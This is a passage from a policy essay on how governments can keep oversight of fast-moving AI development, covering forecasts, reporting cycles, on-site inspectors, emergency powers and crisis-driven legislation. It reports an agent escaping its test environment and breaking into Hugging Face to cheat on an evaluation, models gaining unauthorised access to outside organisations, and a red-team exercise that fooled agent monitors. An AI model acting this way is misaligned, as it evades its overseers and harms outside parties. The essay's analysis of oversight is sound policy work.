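| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their staff | Mid-2028 |

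The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it seems because METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecasts and its estimate was itself very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues estimated the part of the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They posted the update quickly and could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to discount the February date in particular.

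The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Other forecasters differ widely. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

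People designing institutions shouldn't rely on any one of these dates, but they can learn from the size of the revision. In August, the group's most bullish member saw a 50% chance of an AI that could work as a researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027. An annual report printed in August would have carried the older forecast until the following summer.

### The slower view

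The best-known case for expecting slower change comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anybody losing control of it. A new ability has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which takes much longer than the invention. In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

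In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since stated the conditions more precisely. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself recursively. He takes this possibility seriously but is not "particularly losing sleep over it". In September, responding to Anthropic's figures on automated research, he argued that people were confusing several different things. Handing a task to AI does not automate the whole process it belongs to, automating a process does not guarantee faster progress, and faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

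His evidence comes from software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same pattern in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between, which is hard to write down. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks regulators should concentrate on research loops that run without people.

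METR's assessment, published several weeks later, counts against part of this argument because automation seems to have sped up progress at one company. But much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and it is little help in predicting how soon schools, courts or hospitals will change. AI could change society slowly even if progress inside AI companies is fast.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and the AI 2027 scenario, but an institution may not need one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, yearly reports are adequate for most of AI's social effects, but someone still has to watch for the discontinuity that would prove them wrong, and a yearly report is a poor way to do that. Both views therefore support frequent measurement inside a handful of companies, though they differ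 on how much else governments need to speed up.

### Updates between reports

The simplest remedy is to publish short updates between the main editions. The International AI Safety Report published two, in October and November 2025, before its second edition in February 2026. Companies also publish more than once a year. Anthropic's risk report comes out every three to six months, and the August edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

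Frequent updates mainly take staff time, which is easy to underestimate. In the spring, the AI Futures Project announced a tentative plan to revise its forecasts every quarter (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the next revision did not appear until mid-August because staff had been busy with other publications and with changes to their model. The project is a small group with no ministers to consult, so a public body with a legal process would find a quarterly schedule even harder.

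Frequent reporting also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a problem. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in the automated filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse. It had gone unnoticed for eleven months, nearly twice the six months the report covered, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. A useful update would probably be a page or two long and repeat the same few measurements each time. Ministers could be required to answer it only if one of the figures had passed a stated value.

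### Reviews that start with an event

A review can also start when a company finishes a new model rather than on a fixed date. For example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Drug regulation combines the two approaches. In the United States, a manufacturer must report on a new drug's side effects every quarter for the first three years, when people know least about the drug, and yearly after that. It also has 15 days to report any side effect that is serious and unexpected.

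A review of a new AI model should start when the company's staff begin to use it, because public release is often too late. The same SiliconANGLE article reports that Anthropic had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that it had not released. A company can use such a model for its own research for months, and that use is the most likely to speed up AI development. A rule tied to release would miss it and would give companies a reason to keep their strongest models to themselves. Somebody would also have to define how much a model must change to count as new. Companies would press reviewers to finish quickly, since every week of review could delay a launch.

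A threshold can also trigger a review, but only if someone measures the quantity often enough to notice when it crosses the threshold. Anthropic's policy lets the trust that oversees the company request an outside review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one for the August edition.

### Staff who are already inside

Permanent access shortens the delay most, because nobody has to wait for a report to learn what is happening. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. Keeping a team of that size at each of five developers all year would take 12 or 13 people, while the Climate Change Committee has about 65.

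Access is evidently a bigger obstacle than money. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and any of the four companies in its spring review could have withdrawn at any point without the public being told. A legal right of entry for reviewers would prevent such withdrawals.

An outsider working inside an AI company can find weaknesses that they could not discover by reading an annual report. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and had disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

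American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s and rotate them so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. In banking, by contrast, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made in London, even though its main federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the portfolio out of reports to the regulator. Inspectors inside a company need to know what to ask for, and the company needs to face a penalty for leaving things out.

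### Powers agreed in advance

Fast information helps little if the government then needs a year to pass a law. When depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007, the authorities had no special procedure for a failing bank. Five months later Parliament passed an emergency law and the government nationalised Northern Rock. Parliament then gave the Bank of England permanent powers to take over and sell failing banks. In March 2023 the Bank of England used these powers to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC over a weekend.

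An AI regulator could have a similar power to order a company to restore human review, or to stop using a model internally while somebody examines it. Suppose staff on site noticed a change within a month and the regulator needed another month to act. A quantity that doubles every four months would grow to about 1.4 times its original size in those two months, compared with 9.5 times under the annual cycle.

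The drawback is that officials make large decisions before anyone can debate them, possibly based on a measurement that turns out to be wrong. Bank regulators can draw on balance sheets and long experience of bank failures, neither of which an AI regulator would have at first. It would make sense for any order to expire after two or three months unless legislators confirmed it.

### If AI weakens the institutions themselves

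All of these remedies give officials more to read and less time to read it, and the obvious response is to pass some of the work to AI. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that people could lose control of government this way. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, already exists and helps decide which problems people see.

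In this argument, systems that compete for attention fill the agenda with visible crises, and governments move their analysts from prevention to emergencies. Human deliberation begins to look slow and expensive beside AI, so officials delegate more decisions to it. People who no longer make decisions lose the skill, which makes further delegation seem sensible. Once human capacity falls below some level, rebuilding it costs more than any government would choose to spend, and elections continue without deciding much.

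Sahoo turns this into an equation:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δD − α)

Capacity is an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends. D is the share of resource decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and it rises as capacity falls. The paper sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 0.08, and α, which applies only in years when people don't use their capacity, at 0.09.

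With these values, capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. The ordinary remedies, which are registers where people can challenge AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. (A chart in the same paper gives 18 years without the remedies and 25 with them.) With faster or slower rates of loss, the time without remedies ranges from 8 to 50 years.

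The finding that ordinary remedies only delay the loss of capacity follows from the form of the equation. The bracketed term can never be greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but cannot rise. Hiring and training a thousand analysts would not raise a government's capacity in the model, because it has no term for recruitment or learning. Sahoo reports that a full package of reforms leads to recovery, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery.

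The dates depend on the level below which recovery becomes impossible, which the paper never gives. If AI makes every decision and people's skills go unused, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, falling to half its starting level in less than four years, a tenth in about twelve, and a fortieth in about twenty. Any of these could be the threshold, so the model could support almost any timetable.

Sahoo says the rates of loss come from earlier research, but several of the references don't seem to fit. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month. The source for the effect of privatising British prisons is a book from 1989, three years before the first privately run prison opened there. Sahoo also says that American spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% of all federal spending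 to 52%. But $150 billion was about a twentieth of federal spending in 2007, so the percentages must refer to something else. Even if the figures were right, they would describe budgets after a financial crisis and would not be direct evidence about AI.

The model therefore doesn't support either figure, 15 years or 35, though its mechanism is more plausible. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests, but doesn't prove, that experts can lose skill within months of getting AI help. Sahoo also describes "legitimacy laundering", in which people trust a system because they have a formal right to challenge its decisions, even though AI handles the challenges and hardly any succeed. Code review already has a mild version of this problem, because a change can be recorded as reviewed without a person having read it.

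Delegation can also add to human capacity, although the equation rules this out. The AI tool that Ho and colleagues used to search state laws for reporting requirements helped legislators see their own system better. Whether AI strengthens or weakens an oversight body probably depends on whether its staff can still tell when the AI is wrong. Sahoo suggests measures that would help to find out, such as how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations, and a civil service could start collecting both now.

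### Protected budgets and compulsory deliberation

Sahoo mainly proposes prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change, and a rule that people must deliberate on high-impact decisions even when AI could decide faster. Sahoo acknowledges that both waste resources in the short run.

California has tried something like the first. Since 1988 its constitution has guaranteed schools a minimum level of funding, which the legislature can suspend only by a two-thirds vote. It did so in 2004 and 2010, when money was short, but the constitution also requires the state to restore the funding as revenue recovers. However, the guarantee has made the rest of the budget harder to adjust, and schools have millions of parents and teachers to defend them. An AI oversight body needs far less money, so fixed five-year budgets set by ordinary law might give it most of the protection while limiting elected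 legislators much less.

Compulsory deliberation is harder to design, because a rule can require someone to be present without making them think. The EU AI Act contains a narrow version. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, until two people have separately confirmed it. Compliance with this rule is at least possible to check. Sahoo doesn't say which government decisions would count as high-impact or what deliberating on them would involve.

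The rule also conflicts with the need for speed. A regulator that must debate every order will act late. If it instead lets AI both measure the risk and choose the response, it will act quickly but may gradually lose the ability to judge either. It probably makes most sense to require debate for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as ending human review of a whole class of AI systems. A temporary order to keep people involved can be issued first and debated afterwards.

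## Is it better to prepare for a crisis than to hold attention?

Commissions, reviews and triggers are meant to keep a government working on a problem through years when few people care about it. If nobody can hold political attention for long, supporters of AI regulation might do better to draft laws, negotiate agreements and build contacts now, and use them when a shock makes action possible.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this case for international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House. They think binding cooperation on AI is close to impossible now, because the United States and China each want an advantage, smaller countries fear losing access to the technology, and companies have far more money and information than regulators. A crisis could make inaction worse than cooperation. They don't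 want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

### Which disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared what Congress did after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

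Congress's response depended less on the size of the disaster than one might expect. Scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes were well organised, and after each large one they pressed Congress to reduce the damage from the next. No comparable group pressed Congress about hurricanes, so it talked mostly about relief. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether new policies dealt with a cause that the event had revealed, since a legislature can act without learning anything. He thought learning was more likely when an event led people to debate ideas about its causes and remedies.

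Several well-known reforms fit this account, because much of the material existed before the shock:

| Shock | Response | Time taken | What existed already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two treaties on warning other countries and helping them | 5 months | International guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Bills that Congress had debated for more than a decade |
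| Attacks of September 2001 | US aviation security law | 10 weeks | Recommendations from two earlier commissions |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | US Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | Regulators, and a 2007 proposal for a consumer agency |

The table overstates how much preparation helps. Most new laws resemble an earlier proposal, whether or not that proposal helped them pass, and people rarely write about proposals that were ready before a crisis but still weren't adopted after it.

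### The case for being ready

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises. In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to act. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had the technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. COVID-19 was far larger than WannaCry but produced few lasting international arrangements, which Wilkinson and colleagues blame on disputes about the virus's origin, distrust of experts and the weakness of the World Health Organization.

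From this they conclude that a shock is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and some body already has the job of coordinating. Their recommendations follow from that:

- Governments should draft treaties in separate modules, with agreed "red lines", so that they can adapt the text to the crisis that occurs.
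- National AI safety institutes should get a formal role in emergencies, and the money to perform it.
- Each country should have emergency powers that start under conditions defined beforehand and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny.
- Developers should build in ways to shut their systems down, and allied governments should form joint teams of technical experts.
- Officials should set up private channels to their foreign counterparts and rehearse with simulated crises.

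Most of this preparation would be worth doing even if no crisis came. The claim that progress needs a crisis has less support, because all three case studies are crises and can't show how often governments act without one. The paper's best example of a prepared text counts against the claim. American officials had drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before countries agreed on it at Kigali in 2016, and no disaster prompted that agreement. Domestic laws may also be easier to pass than treaties. California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws for advanced AI before any AI disaster. The Illinois bill passed before a federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

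### The American alarm of autumn 2026

Events that summer and autumn partly tested the strategy. In July an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

The larger wave of concern came in September. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that it began with a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, were calling for urgent action.

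By Birkland's definition, the break-in was a modest focusing event because it revealed the possibility of greater harm. Coxon's post was a warning and had no victims. The autumn was therefore a weaker test than a disaster would have been, but Congress was unusually well prepared. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the federal AI standards centre into law. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its main requirements for developers include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

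On 16 September, ten members from both parties told House leaders that the recent incidents were "warning shots" and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved (Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

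When the alarm began, the House had only four working days left to act before the November election. Solender reports that Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but gave no sign of wanting anything broader. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognised problem and a finished proposal, but the politicians who set the agenda did not want to connect them.

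Congress had enacted very little on AI before this. The law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed one enacted law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act deals with intimate images published without consent, including fakes made with AI. The defence act passed in December 2025 also includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

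By early December 2026, the alarm had not produced a federal safety law for advanced AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes the main bills as still in committee. Congress often adds late provisions to defence bills, and the next one was still a draft on 8 December, according to the date on the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

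Three months is too soon to judge, given that Congress took 17 months to legislate after the Exxon Valdez spill. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and many have promised to take up AI. But bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. It is also unclear how strong a mandate Democrats have on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said the election had made AI a major campaign issue across the country, but Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue.

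### Did slow risks gain from the alarm?

The proposals from these months deal with several different dangers:

| Proposal | Main danger it addresses | Would it keep going in quiet years? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic harm from the most powerful models | Yes, through audits and assessments |
| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu and Moran) | Loss of control over an AI system | Yes, as a design rule |
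| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Takeover or extinction | Yes, while the law lasted |
| Standards centre in law | Mainly security risks | Yes, as a standing body |
| Reporting by the Pentagon's large AI contractors | Risks from models already in military use | Probably, through reports |

The last proposal is a bipartisan Senate bill from October, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

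Capability accumulation clearly gained attention. A proposal to pause development addresses the whole trend, and politicians had rarely discussed a pause so openly. The erosion of oversight gained much less attention. None of the proposals is mainly about whether people still check AI output carefully, although an audit or a contractor's report could cover that.

The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched on 19 November with three co-chairs and 26 other founding members, seven of whom are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026) lists five tasks: promoting legislation, responding to incidents, informing congressional offices, raising public awareness and shaping the agenda. The list does not include following a trend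 over several years. Experts will brief members when "significant AI safety incidents or developments occur". A steady decline in code review could count as a development, but somebody would first have to measure it and persuade the caucus that it was significant.

Another appeal with a similar focus came in late September, when the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, urged President Trump to work with China on testing and incident reporting. It also asked for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure.

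On the available evidence, alarm about cyberattacks and takeover scenarios mostly didn't affect how much attention the erosion of oversight received, though it advanced some bills that could later help address that risk. The erosion of oversight was already getting little attention, so "crowded out" would be too strong. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that fear of catastrophe doesn't make people care less about other AI harms. However, nobody seems to have counted how often Congress discussed the erosion of oversight before and after September.

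The FRONTIER Act is the most promising of these. It would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident it defines need not involve harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. It would also require GAO to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. These provisions would produce information even in years without a disaster, and nearly all of their content was in the bill before the September alarm. But the commentary complains that the government could see a lot and "still only act on large events".

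### Why a slow risk can't wait for a shock

Some slow risks, such as the erosion of oversight and gradual disempowerment, may never cause a focusing event, which must be sudden by Birkland's definition.

A shock may also come too late. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, the event that gets everyone's attention is the collapse itself. Even after a milder event, legislation takes time. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, and an AI capability that doubles every four months would grow about 19-fold in that time. And if companies had already let their experienced reviewers go, few people would be able to do the human review that a new law required.

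Legislators also tend to guard against the last event. The Oil Pollution Act required new tankers to have double hulls, and tanker spills became much rarer. But the next major American spill, in 2010, came from a drilling rig. For rigs, the same act had capped a company's liability for damages at $75 million on top of clean-up costs, a tiny fraction of what BP eventually paid. The bridge inspections that followed the 1967 collapse similarly overlooked faults in design. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, a congressman wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment is sensible to regulate, but nobody had a comparable event to cite in favour of a clause on human review.

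The difficulties multiply. For a strategy that relies on a shock,

chance of success = chance of a shock in time × chance that it leads to a law × chance that the law covers the slow risk

Suppose, for illustration, that these three probabilities are 50%, 50% and 30%. The strategy then has a 7.5% chance of success. If good preparation raises the second probability to 70% and the third to 60%, the chance of success nearly triples to 21%, which is a strong reason to prepare. But it can never exceed the first probability, which preparation doesn't change and which could be far below 50% for the erosion of oversight.

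### Where standing bodies come from

Supporters of the crisis strategy can reasonably reply that permanent institutions often result from a burst of attention. Downs expected governments to create most agencies near the peak of public concern. Proposals for an AI committee also gained support during the September alarm. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants one modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, the year after Hiroshima. That committee kept nuclear matters before Congress for three decades, but it became such a reliable promoter of nuclear power that Congress abolished it in 1977. A specialist committee can also keep an issue on the agenda while making it easier for everyone else to ignore. One senior Democrat told Solender that a select committee on AI could "do that work for me".

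Britain's Climate Change Act only partly supports the case for preparing for a crisis. The campaign group Friends of the Earth had helped to draft a bill by 2005, so a text was ready when the political opportunity came. But that opportunity arose from competition between the parties, without a disaster. Over the next two years the Conservatives competed with Labour on the environment, more than 400 MPs signed a motion asking for a climate law, and a government review by the economist Nicholas Stern put the costs of inaction on the front pages. Ministers promised a law in November 2006. Parliament finished it in November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed. By then, the issue had a formal bill with a timetable, which kept it moving when the financial crisis could easily have distracted ministers.

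In 2007 the Dutch government appointed a committee under Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, to advise on protecting the country from rising seas, although no flood had forced it to act. The committee reported in September 2008, and its proposals led to the Delta Fund and the Delta Commissioner. It had to create much of the urgency itself. It shared its name with the committee that ministers had appointed within weeks of the 1953 flood, and it presented its work as a continuation of that committee's.

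"Without a flood" needs some qualification. High rivers had forced about 250,000 Dutch people from their homes in 1995, and Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans in 2005. The Netherlands also had a large state water agency and elected water boards that were centuries old. A country with institutions like these can put a slow risk on the agenda without waiting for a shock, but a country without them may need a shock, or at least a contest between parties. Almost no country has such institutions for human oversight of AI. That makes the next burst of attention valuable, whatever causes it, and a standing body could do a lot to make use of it.

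### Before the window opens and before it closes

An institution that wants to use a crisis to draw attention to a slow-moving risk needs measurements from before the crisis, because it can't collect them afterwards. If its records show that reviewers caught 80% of planted errors two years ago and 65% last month, it can show legislators the decline when a crisis gets their attention.

It also needs a standard set of questions to ask after any AI incident, such as who was supposed to check the system, how much time they had, and when anyone had last tested whether they could do it. Sudden events often result from problems that built up slowly. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that the attack used, but many organisations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it. Investigators who look only at the attacker will miss this sort of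 neglect.

Finally, the body should have a short clause on human oversight ready for legislators to add to whichever bill is already advancing, because a complete rival bill would arrive too late. The existing bill will probably be about cyberattacks or escaped models, so the clause has to fit within it.

While a crisis has the public's attention, supporters should use their influence to get whatever will be hardest to get later. For a slow risk, that means the body's legal existence, its right to companies' data, several years of funding, a date for its first report and a duty on ministers to reply. Regulators can work out thresholds and test methods later, since people writing a law in a hurry will probably get them wrong. Governments did something similar after the 2008 financial crisis, when they agreed to score the largest banks every year. A bank whose score passes a set value automatically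 faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. The scoring has continued even though most voters have stopped thinking about bank failures.

Emergency powers are the exception, and should expire unless legislators renew them.

The FRONTIER Act could do some of this with only a few added lines, and its sponsors have to reintroduce the bill in January anyway. Incident reports under the Act could record whether a person had reviewed the system's action and how long the review took. GAO's yearly report on auditors could also cover whether the audits test human oversight.
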